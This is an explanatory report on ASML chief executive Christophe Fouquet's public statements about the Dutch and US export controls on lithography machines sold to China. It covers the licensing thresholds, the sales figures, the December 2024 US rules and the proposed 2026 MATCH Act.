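# Christophe Fouquet on Dutch and US export rules for lithography machines

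## The machines, and the export rules in force when Fouquet took over

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. No other company makes the most advanced type. Advanced chips have military as well as civilian uses, and since 2019 the Dutch and US governments have gradually restricted which of these machines ASML may ship to China. By the time Christophe Fouquet became chief executive in April 2024, the two governments had set several limits on which models ASML could ship there, and those limits sometimes differed.

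### What the machines do

A lithography machine is a kind of projector. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, light passes through a mask carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, optics shrink the pattern, and the light prints it on a wafer with a photosensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer this way, and each layer has to line up with the one beneath it.

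A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that one exposure can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the manufacturing process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). They are called "immersion" machines because they hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, whereas a dry machine's cannot exceed 1. With those numbers, the formula gives a resolution limit of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a lower numerical aperture, but their light's much shorter wavelength of 13.5 nm more than compensates.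 ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists their resolution as 13 nm, which no DUV machine can reach in a single exposure.

Chipmakers can print finer lines than a machine can produce in a single exposure by using multi-patterning. In the simplest version, they print half the lines of a dense layer with one mask, then print the other half in the gaps with a second. A more elaborate version, self-aligned quadruple patterning, prints one coarse set of lines and then uses deposition and etching to turn each line into four. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked through the example of the "5 nm" generation from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, in which metal lines repeat every 28 nm. (Generation names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels and do not measure anything on the chip.) With quadruple patterning, the machine only needs to print a pattern that repeats every 112 nm, with lines and gaps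 of 56 nm, which an immersion machine can do comfortably.

So immersion machines can make chips that most manufacturers would rather make with EUV. According to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, TSMC and Intel both did this at 7 nm, but production took longer and yields were probably lower, meaning fewer working chips per wafer. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, did it too, and its 7 nm processor went on sale in a Huawei phone in August 2023. When SemiAnalysis took apart a newer SMIC chip in 2026, it found logic as dense as TSMC's "6 nm" generation, though SMIC needed much heavier multi-patterning and did not match TSMC on cost or maturity.

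Older machines became a matter of security policy because withholding EUV makes advanced chips more expensive for China and harder to produce in volume, but does not stop production at 7 nm. A government that wants to do more has to restrict immersion machines, which chipmakers also use to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

### The Dutch rules

The EUV restriction began when an export licence expired in 2019. The Dutch government had given ASML permission in 2018 to ship one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law at the time covered a foreign-made machine bound for China only if US components made up more than 25% of its value, and a Commerce Department audit reportedly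 put ASML's machine below that. US officials then lobbied the Dutch government. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019. The licence expired unused on 30 June, and in July Rutte received an intelligence report during a visit to the White House. The Dutch government did not renew the licence and has licensed no EUV sale to China since.

On 8 March 2023 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the government would next require export licences for the most advanced immersion machines. Her letter, the Government of the Netherlands' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) ("arms export policy"), set out three aims: to prevent unwanted uses of Dutch goods, such as in weapons; to avoid long-term strategic dependence; and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first is a security aim in the narrow sense. The minister would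 have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international agreement that coordinates export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. But Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so she chose a national list.

That list took effect on 1 September 2023, through Government of the Netherlands' *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), an order on advanced chipmaking equipment. It forbids export of the listed equipment without a licence from the minister. For lithography machines with 193 nm light, the order applies two tests together:

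- the machine can print features of 45 nm or less, by the Rayleigh formula with k1 at 0.25;
- its overlay error is no more than 1.50 nm.

Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of an existing one. By the arithmetic above, any immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 meets the first criterion, so overlay determines which of them need a licence. Overlay is a sensible criterion because multi-patterning depends on successive patterns landing in exactly the right place. The order gives no model numbers, but ASML wrote the day it came out, in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), that the NXT:2000i and every later immersion model would need a licence and the older ones would not.

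The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the measure as "country-neutral", and neither that announcement nor the order names China. ASML expected the government to decide applications case by case. But in January 2024 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that ASML would get no licences for China for the NXT:2000i and up, and that the Dutch and US governments had told the company so the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2024). The licence requirement was therefore in effect a ban on exporting these models to China.

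### The US rule, and the licence withdrawn at the end of 2023

The Dutch order left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, two older immersion machines. ASML had said earlier, in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), that less advanced immersion machines served makers of mature chips well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*, both models have a resolution of 38 nm and are also good enough, with multi-patterning, for 7 nm-class chips.

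The US closed part of this gap on its own in October 2023. Its rules can bind a company in Veldhoven because US export law applies to goods as well as to companies, and still covers a US-made part after it leaves the country. A foreign manufacturer that builds such a part into a machine may therefore need a US licence to ship the machine to a third country. The law normally disregards small amounts of US content, under a *de minimis* threshold. This was the 25% test that had frustrated US officials over EUV. The US also claims control over goods made abroad with US technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

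For the older immersion machines, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took the first route and set the threshold for US content at zero. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers machines with an overlay error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, the range just outside the Dutch cut-off. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained to clients that any amount of US content now brought such a machine under US control.

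The rule applies only when the machine will be used to develop or produce "advanced-node" chips, which for logic chips means roughly the 16/14 nm generation and below. ASML could therefore ship an NXT:1980i to one Chinese factory without a US licence but need one for another. The rule also does not apply if the exporting country has the same equipment on its own control list, a condition that only Japan met at first. The Netherlands could regain control of licensing by listing the two machines itself, as it did in September 2024.

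ASML first said, in its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), that the rule would affect "a limited number of fabs" (chip factories) and would not materially change its financial outlook. Three months later, Dassen similarly expected "a handful of fabs" to be refused the two older models, and put the combined effect of the controls at 10% to 15% of ASML's sales in China. China had provided about a quarter of total sales in 2023, so the loss would be at most about 3% or 4% of the total. ASML could tolerate that because it was selling all it could make of its other products, but these figures show little about how the rule affected the factories concerned.

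The Dutch order had been in force since September 2023, but ASML held licences to deliver some of its newer immersion machines until the end of that year. In the last change before Fouquet took over, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of customers in China. ASML announced this on 1 January 2024 in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). Under the order, the minister may withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

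In its statement, ASML attributed the decision to the Dutch government. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024) traced it to Washington. They said that the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the Dutch government late in 2023, that Dutch officials suggested the Americans approach ASML directly, and that ASML cancelled some shipments at US request. Both accounts could be true, but if the sources are right, a valid Dutch licence protected ASML less than its terms implied, and a chief executive planning deliveries to China had to watch US officials as closely as the Dutch ministry. By April 2024, US officials were also pressing the Dutch to restrict maintenance of machines already in China.

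### China's share of sales in mid-2024

Fouquet took over in the second quarter of 2024, when China was by far ASML's largest market. TechNode's *China accounts for nearly half of ASML's Q2 revenue* (2024) gives China's share for April to June as 49%. That is a share of net system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades, rather than of total revenue as the headline suggests. ASML (2024) reported total net sales of €6,243 million for the quarter, of which €1,482 million came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. System sales were therefore about €4.76 billion, and China's share of them was roughly €2.3 billion, or about 37% of total revenue.

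The 49% share was unusually high. China's share had been 8% in the first quarter of 2023 and 24% in the second, then jumped to 46% in the third as Chinese buyers hurried to import machines ahead of the Dutch rules. Dassen gave another reason for the strong 2023 figures. Chinese customers had placed many of the orders by the end of 2022, and ASML could fill them only when demand from customers elsewhere shifted. By mid-2024, according to TechNode, Chinese demand had moved mainly to DUV machines that no rule restricted. So the controls had changed what China bought from ASML but had not yet reduced how much it spent. Any further extension of the controls to less advanced machines would therefore affect a much larger business than the earlier extensions had.

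### Fouquet's first statements

On 30 November 2023, the day ASML (2023) announced his planned appointment, Fouquet told reporters that nobody should expect him to be "turning the table". He said he had helped set the company's strategy and embraced it entirely. On export controls, he said ASML had a "message of caution" for anyone who sought its opinion and would stay true to it, the trade journal AJOT reported. He argued that the chip industry had grown through collaboration and needed all its players, but he did not name a rule he wanted changed.

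He was more specific in July 2024, in an interview with the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*. *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology* (Lim, 2024) summarises his view that China was ten years behind the United States in chip technology and would struggle to recreate ASML's EUV machines. The ten-year estimate is hard to test because the gap depends on what one measures. The SMIC-made phone processor that SemiAnalysis examined in 2026 performed about as well as leading Android phones had three years earlier, though it was further behind in energy efficiency. But that comparison is between finished chips, and SMIC made its chip without EUV. Building an EUV machine is a different task that would probably take a Chinese company much longer, and Fouquet's estimate is easier to defend if he was referring to that.

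The rest of the interview was about older chips. Fouquet said that carmakers, including German ones, needed many more of them, that Western firms were not investing enough, and that Europe could not cover half its own needs. "There is no point in stopping someone from producing something you need," he told the paper, in a passage quoted by The Edge Malaysia. ASML had an obvious interest in this view, since Chinese makers of older chips were among its best customers. His point about supply is still fair, and it addresses the European worry at the time that China would flood the market. It does much less to address the American worry, because an NXT:1980i that a factory buys for car chips can also print 7 nm-class layers.

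On Dutch radio the same weekend, Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, had attacked the motives behind the restrictions. He said the debate over chips and China was running on "ideology" and not on facts or data, and that officials in Washington had come to see him as a "friend" of China. He had retired by then and could speak freely, though he had also criticised the controls while in office. Fouquet, by contrast, told governments that wanted to slow China down to build factories of their own first.

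## Sales licences from September 2024 to January 2025

On 6 September 2024, two months after Fouquet's *Handelsblatt* interview, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, Reinette Klever, announced that ASML would need a Dutch licence to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from the next day. The US had required its own licence for some shipments of these two machines since October 2023, so the Dutch decision mainly changed which government ASML had to ask.

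### How licensing of the two older machines moved to The Hague

The transfer depends on one paragraph of the US export regulations, section 734.4(a)(3), which BIS (the Bureau of Industry and Security) administers. This is the provision of October 2023 that set the threshold for US content at zero for the two machines when they are bound for advanced-node factories. It does not apply if the exporting country has the equipment on its own control list, as Japan has had since July 2023. The transfer then follows in three steps:

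1. The amended Dutch order, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) (the *Staatscourant* is the Dutch government gazette), adds machines with an overlay error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, the same range as in the US rule.
2. From 7 September the Netherlands therefore has the equipment on its own list, and the zero threshold no longer covers machines shipped from there.
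3. The usual 25% allowance for US content returns, and ASML asks The Hague for a licence instead of Washington.

The last step works only if US parts make up no more than 25% of the two machines' value. ASML evidently believes they are within that limit, because it cited this paragraph when it announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government for licences.

According to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, the US Commerce Department updated its own rules the day before the Dutch change, and the Dutch adopted US wording in the passages on lithography. The change addressed questions from members of the Dutch parliament about what the 2023 US rule meant for Dutch sovereignty, as well as ASML's difficulty keeping up with two sets of licensing requirements.

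ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called the requirement a "technical change" that would "harmonize" licensing and leave the company's financial outlook unchanged. This is a fair description of the expected effect on sales, but it omits that the Dutch requirement is broader than the American one. The US required a licence for an NXT:1980i only when the machine was going to a factory for advanced-node chips. The Dutch require one for every export outside the EU, so ASML now needed a Dutch licence to sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese maker of car chips, a sale that had previously needed no licence from either government.

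The effect of this depended on how the Dutch used their new discretion. The explanatory note in the Staatscourant forecast nine licence applications at first and five a year after that, with an annual administrative cost to industry of €15,000 to €25,000. Those numbers are small for a company with ASML's sales in China, so officials probably expected each licence to cover many shipments. ASML's forecast of no financial effect makes sense only if it expected the Dutch to refuse roughly the same factories that the Americans had been refusing, and to approve the others.

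### "Economically motivated"

Two days before the announcement, on 4 September, Fouquet told a Citi investor conference in New York that the US-led campaign to restrict ASML's exports had become more "economically motivated" over time, and that the national security case for it was "getting harder and harder" to make. He expected more pressure for restrictions but also more push-back, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, and hoped the two would settle into "a certain equilibrium" that gave the company some clarity and stability.

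This was probably not an attack on the Dutch listing. According to the explanatory note, the government involved the industry in preparing the change, so Fouquet very likely knew about it in advance. The unresolved dispute at the time was over servicing machines already in Chinese factories. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, had said a few days earlier that he would weigh ASML's economic interests carefully.

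Klever gave only security reasons for her decision. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she said that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment, "especially in the current geopolitical context". The government argued that a buyer can combine the machines with technology from other countries to make advanced chips, which can play a key role in advanced military applications. It did not name China or identify a weapon or a customer.

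Fouquet's remarks in New York supported part of her argument. He told the same conference that Chinese chipmakers would be able to reach 7 nm, 5 nm and eventually 3 nm with DUV machines, which is beyond the limits Washington was trying to enforce. He said yields would get worse with each generation, so the chips would cost too much to succeed commercially. That is a strong point for a phone maker, but a weaker one for a military buyer, which needs far fewer chips and may be willing to pay a great deal for each. If older immersion machines can eventually make 3 nm chips, even at a very high price, the security case for controlling them is easier to make than it was in 2019, when the argument was about EUV.

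Fouquet's claim about motives was better supported. US officials described aims that go beyond keeping chips out of weapons. When BIS issued new rules three months later, one of its two stated objectives was to impair China's development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem", and the rule's background section cited damage to "the technology leadership of the United States and its allies". The Dutch letter to parliament of March 2023 had also listed technological leadership among its aims. Officials would reply that leadership in chips is a security matter, and the US documents do make that connection. But a policy with this aim also protects American toolmakers from future Chinese competitors. Fouquet was right that the security and commercial motives had become hard to separate, though this does not show that the security motive was a pretext.

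China's commerce ministry made a cruder version of the complaint. On 8 September it said it was "dissatisfied" with the Dutch decision and accused the US of coercing other countries into tighter controls to preserve "its global hegemony", according to South China Morning Post's *China blames US ‘coercion’ for new Dutch export controls*. It urged the Dutch not to abuse export controls and to protect the common interests of Chinese and Dutch companies. The US had certainly pressured the Netherlands for years, but this time the Dutch were taking over a restriction that Washington had already imposed alone. A Chinese factory that would have been refused an NXT:1980i under the US rule was therefore no worse off if The Hague refused it instead.

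### The appeals to Europe

At the Bloomberg Technology Summit in London on 22 October 2024, Fouquet said that the US would clearly keep pressing its allies for more restrictions. He asked what was right for the Netherlands and then "What is right for Europe?", according to South China Morning Post's *ASML CEO sees US pressure building for more China semiconductor restrictions*. He also argued that Chinese customers were focusing on "mainstream semiconductors", which he called very different from AI.

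If China is mostly buying machines for ordinary chips, as Fouquet argued, the military worry shrinks, but the commercial worry that Chinese factories will flood the world market with those chips grows. The trade journalist Paul van Gerven pointed this out in his report on the summit, *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU* (van Gerven, 2024), which gives the fear of a flood as a possible reason for further limits on ASML's exports. Fouquet was in effect answering the security case for limits with a fact that strengthens the economic case, and he had objected to that economic motive in September.

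Fouquet welcomed "a more rational discussion" and said he liked to think that European authorities would "do what's right for them", but he did not ask European governments for any particular change. He also said ASML had no plans to expand abroad, and that the geopolitical situation gave it more reason to stay in the Netherlands and build relations with policymakers who could protect its interests.

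By March 2025 Fouquet was using sharper language, telling *The Economist* that Europe had to "decide for itself what it wants" and not take orders from others (quoted in van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*). He added that European champions might leave if they did not get the support they needed. Coming from ASML, this was not much of a threat. Van Gerven noted that a company with such a large European supply chain could never realistically have left, and Fouquet himself had recently told the Dutch television programme *Buitenhof* that the likelihood of staying was "extremely high".

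Van Gerven judged Fouquet more outspoken about the US restrictions than Wennink had been. That seems right about the motives behind the restrictions, judging by what the two men said in office. The larger problem with Fouquet's appeal for Europe to decide for itself is that it assumes Europe would choose looser controls. The Dutch government already claimed to be deciding for itself. In December 2024 its foreign ministry said that it shared American concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, and that every country made its own assessment of threats to its security. The government added more controls on the basis of its assessment between Fouquet's London and *Economist* interviews.

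### The US rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before the end of the Biden administration, the US issued its third major package of chip controls on China. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists the contents:

- new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, among them lithography, etching, deposition, and metrology and inspection (the machines that measure printed patterns and look for defects);
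- new controls on three types of software tools, including software that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips;
- new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors;
- 140 additions to the Entity List, the US register of organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. They included chip factories, Chinese toolmakers and investment companies.

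The most important part for companies outside the US was a pair of new foreign direct product rules. The first covers specified equipment going from anywhere in the world to China and some other destinations. The second covers a wider range of equipment going to companies that BIS has marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List for their part in China's efforts to make advanced chips.

Both rules can place a foreign machine under US jurisdiction if it contains a chip from a factory that used certain US tools. BIS explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that such tools are so common that an exporter should treat even a single chip as a warning sign that the rule applies. Every modern lithography machine contains chips, so on this test alone the US could have claimed control over practically everything ASML sells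 to the customers concerned, whatever the value of the American parts.

The US chose not to apply certain of its new licence requirements to shipments from Veldhoven. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) names 33 countries that are excluded from them, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. BIS said it excluded these countries because their governments belong to international export control regimes and have the authority to control the key equipment themselves. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the US needed its allies "on board". Teng, in *ASML sticks to guidance despite new US curbs on China's tech advancement*, reported that the US had put ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron on an exemption list, but the regulations list countries, not companies, so whether a company benefits depends on where it exports from and where its parent is based.

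The exemption does not cover everything an ASML subsidiary might do elsewhere. For Footnote 5 companies, the rule still requires a US licence when a firm with a Dutch parent transfers certain equipment from one user to another inside China, including equipment in the class to which BIS had just moved the older immersion machines. Installing a machine at the factory for which it was exported does not count as a transfer. ASML could therefore ship an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands without a US licence under this rule, but could need one to resell the same machine within China.

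ASML issued two written statements that day. In the first, ASML (2024) said only that it was assessing the rules and that they would not change its long-term scenarios for demand. In the second, reproduced in Silicon Saxony's *ASML* (2024), the company noted the additions of metrology, software and Chinese factories, and warned that exports of immersion machines to those factories could also be affected if the Dutch authorities made a security assessment similar to the American one. It expected no material direct effect in 2024, and an effect in 2025 within the forecast it had already published.

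Under the exemption, ASML did not need US licences for its shipments from the Netherlands. But the US government had published a list of factories that it thought should not receive them, and the September order allowed the Dutch government to block any immersion machine bound for those factories. The Dutch government therefore had to decide whether to do so.

ASML based its scenarios for 2030, with annual sales of €44 billion to €60 billion, on how many wafers the world will need and not on where factories process them. The reassurance about long-term demand therefore assumes that if a Chinese factory cannot buy a machine, a factory somewhere else will eventually buy one to make the same chips. That is plausible for advanced chips, where TSMC and others are keen to expand. It is harder to reconcile with Fouquet's complaint in July that Western companies were investing too little in older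 chips. If he was right, some of the lost Chinese sales of machines for older chips would not reappear elsewhere, or not for a long time.

### The rules of January 2025

As part of the Dutch answer, Klever announced a second extension of the national list on 15 January 2025, to take effect on 1 April. Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes it as covering "a very limited number of technologies and goods", with licences decided case by case for all destinations outside the EU. Klever said the government wanted to keep control over "who gains possession of what technology", and again cited increased security risks.

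The order itself, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), is much more specific. Four of its new entries bear closely on the work of immersion machines:

| New entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Defect inspection | Systems for patterned 300 mm or larger wafers that find defects of 21 nm or less, using short-wavelength light or certain kinds of electron beam |
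| Overlay and focus measurement | Systems accurate to 0.5 nm or better that either fit into the equipment that coats and develops wafers, or can switch wavelength within 25 milliseconds |
| Computational lithography | Software that models and optimises the printing process, for designing DUV masks |
| Throughput upgrades | Equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1% |

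These entries cover equipment that supports multi-patterning, in which a chipmaker prints one layer in several exposures. The chipmaker has to know how accurately each pattern landed on the last, correct the masks for distortions, and find the defects that the extra steps introduce. It also loses output, because each wafer passes through the machine several times. By controlling the supporting equipment, the Dutch government made multi-patterning harder without listing any more lithography machines. The order also added several kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment. Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment* names ASML and ASMI, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, among the few companies affected.

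The new Dutch entries covered metrology and software, as the American ones had in December. They did not copy the American list of factories, because the Dutch order controls goods and leaves the choice of customers to individual licence decisions. The order therefore settled only part of what ASML had raised on 2 December. The Dutch could still grant or refuse licences for immersion machines going to the newly listed factories without changing the published rules.

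The US also issued two rules that month that were not about lithography. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, released on 13 January, set worldwide licence requirements for advanced AI chips, with exemptions for close allies and caps for many other countries. It also controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of the most capable closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the framework. The foundry due diligence rule, released on 15 January, required contract chipmakers and chip packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, for example because its designer was approved. Both rules could affect ASML only indirectly, through its customers' business, and Fouquet does not appear to have commented publicly on either.

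### The forecast for China, and the result

In October 2024, before the December rules, ASML narrowed its 2025 sales forecast to the lower half of the previous range, and its shares fell 16% that day. It expected total net sales of €30 billion to €35 billion, with about 20%, or €6 billion to €7 billion, coming from China.

Teng contrasted the 20% with a Chinese share of nearly half in the first three quarters of 2024, which makes the expected fall look steeper than it was. The second December statement defines the 20% as China's share of total sales, including machines and servicing, while ASML's quarterly figures for China are shares of machine sales alone. The 49% reported for the second quarter of 2024 was only about 37% of total revenue. With servicing included, ASML was therefore forecasting a drop from around 40% to 20%, which is still a fall of about half.

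In ASML's results video of 29 January 2025, Dassen answered the question on export controls. Fouquet attributed ASML's high sales in China to old backlog, as Dassen had done for 2023. By this explanation, China's high share of sales was temporary, and sales there would return to normal once ASML had worked through those orders.

ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, close to the middle of the forecast range, but sales to China were higher than forecast. A 20% share of total sales, as forecast, would have been €6.5 billion. China's reported share was 33%, or about €10.8 billion if that is a share of total sales. ASML usually reports regions as a share of machine sales, however. If that is the case here, and machines made up about three-quarters of the total, as in mid-2024, Chinese customers spent about €8.2 billion on them, plus an unknown amount on servicing. Even on this lower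 estimate, sales to China exceeded the forecast by at least a quarter.

Fouquet correctly predicted that China's share would fall from its 2024 level. But backlog is a poor explanation for sales this high in 2025. Dassen had said that Chinese customers placed many of the delayed orders by the end of 2022, and ASML had been filling them for two years. ASML also knew its order book when it made the forecast, so a backlog that was slow to clear should not have surprised it. More likely, Chinese chipmakers kept placing new orders, whether to equip new factories or to get machines before the next restriction. The second motive had already caused a rush in 2023, and Fouquet's public prediction of more US pressure would have given customers good reason to repeat it.

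## The 2026 US bill to stop sales of immersion machines to China

Fouquet told the London summit in October 2024 that the US would keep pressing its allies for more restrictions. The largest new demand came from Congress in the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would give allied governments a few months to stop sales of immersion machines to China. If they refused, the US Commerce Department would have to stop the sales itself. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, introduced a Senate version on 13 April, with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, among the co-sponsors. As of 5 December 2026, the bill had not become law.

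### Machines, factories and deadlines

The bill would restrict certain machines throughout China, and would restrict almost all equipment at certain factories.

The bill covers "chokepoint" equipment, roughly the tools that China cannot yet make in volume to the market leader's standard. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, these include at least immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etchers, which carve deep, narrow holes into chips at very low temperatures. The ban would cover tools for "advanced and legacy chips", and the inclusion of legacy chips matters most to ASML. At present a Chinese maker of car chips can buy an NXT:1980i if The Hague grants a licence, but under the MATCH Act no Chinese-owned factory could buy one, whatever it made.

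The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would stop sales of immersion machines to China through "countrywide controls", which are licence requirements with a policy of refusing every licence. It exempts factories that already exist when the bill becomes law and belong to companies based outside China and the other "countries of concern". Several Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers own such factories in China.

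This part of the bill covers all factories run by five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It bans sales to them of any product that has any US content or contains a chip that US tools presumably helped to make. That includes even the dry DUV machines that no Dutch rule restricts. SMIC and Hua Hong make large volumes of older chips, so the ban also reaches well beyond advanced production.

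Under the bill, ASML could still sell dry machines to Chinese factories outside the five companies, unless US officials added those machines to the chokepoint list. Nick Reiners, an analyst writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, therefore went slightly too far when he concluded in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026) that the bill would in effect ban ASML from selling new machines to China.

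The House and Senate versions differ on timing and on what triggers US action. The House column below is based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered for the Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April.

| | Senate bill | House text |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies list the machines and factories | within 60 days | within 90 days |
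| Deadline for allies to adopt matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| US controls on allied machines follow | if the agencies certify that diplomacy with that country has failed | unless the agencies certify that all allied suppliers have complied |

The 150-day deadline comes from the Senate bill, though Tom's Hardware wrote that it remained after the April revisions, and news reports in November still used it. With extensions, the Dutch government would have at most 240 days under the Senate bill and 300 under the House text.

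If the deadline passed without a deal, Commerce could claim jurisdiction over ASML's machines directly, or forbid the use of essential US components in machines for China. The second option would be hard for ASML to avoid, because it makes its deep ultraviolet light sources in San Diego. The House text also suggests removing existing licence exemptions for allied countries, which would end the protection that shipments from Veldhoven received in December 2024. It would also require Commerce to write to the chief executives of the foreign toolmakers, presumably including Fouquet, setting out their legal obligations and the penalties.

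An administration would have some room to avoid a confrontation. Under both versions, allied policies would qualify if they have "the same practical effect" as the American controls, and the Commerce and State Departments would help decide which ones do. Reiners also expects the White House to have discretion over enforcement, though he adds that this would leave ASML exposed to the next president's views.

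### The sponsors' case and the Dutch objection

The sponsors argue that US toolmakers obey strict limits while foreign ones fill the gap. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the office of Democratic co-sponsor Rep. Maggie Goodlander, says that allies "have not fully matched" US controls, that China exploits the difference, and that Huawei is advancing rapidly in AI chips. The office of Sen. Andy Kim, the Senate's Democratic co-sponsor, adds that common rules would preserve the US lead in AI and let American firms compete on equal terms. The sponsors say they would prefer an agreement, which the Senate text calls "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

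The playing-field argument works for etching, deposition and inspection, where American companies compete with Dutch and Japanese ones. It works much less well for immersion lithography, because ASML has no American competitor there. For those machines, the sponsors need the security argument.

Two details of the House bill also give some support to Fouquet's 2024 complaint about economic motives. The April revisions softened the treatment of cryogenic etchers, which American firms make, but left the immersion ban intact. Tom's Hardware considered that concession smaller than it looked, since US rules already restrict cryogenic etchers at advanced factories. The House text also forbids any use of the extension that would harm "the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to allied ones.

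The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what the Netherlands can export. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". The Netherlands already requires a licence for every immersion machine that leaves the EU, so it could comply by refusing all applications to export them to China, but it would then be using its own law to carry out a policy it had not chosen.

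Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was trying to stop the bill. Prime minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to 观察者网's *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), a Chinese news report. Jetten has also adopted Fouquet's argument that restricting ASML's access to world markets too much would only speed up Chinese innovation. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should settle export controls by negotiation.

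China's commerce ministry has promised "necessary measures" if the bill passes. Reiners thinks Beijing might well retaliate against the Netherlands as a warning to others, and points out that its 2025 rare-earth controls hurt European companies even though it aimed them at the US.

### The defence bill and the Megaspeed scandal

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors. In June Baumgartner filed a revised text as an amendment with the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor. The revised text would have US agencies identify the chokepoint machines "in consultation with" partners and allies, but would not require their consent (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

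Reiners judged that the bill had looked unlikely to pass, but that a chip-smuggling scandal changed the mood in Washington in November. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of routing Nvidia's AI chips to China. News reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang, who denies giving her sensitive information, resigned and returned to the job 11 days later. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December. Most of the account of the scandal still rests on unnamed officials.

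The scandal involved smuggled Nvidia chips, not lithography machines. It is a reason to police chip sales better, and if anything it shows that China still wants chips it cannot make. But Huang had been, according to Reiners, the most influential opponent of tighter controls, and the scandal weakened him just as Congress was finishing the annual defence bill.

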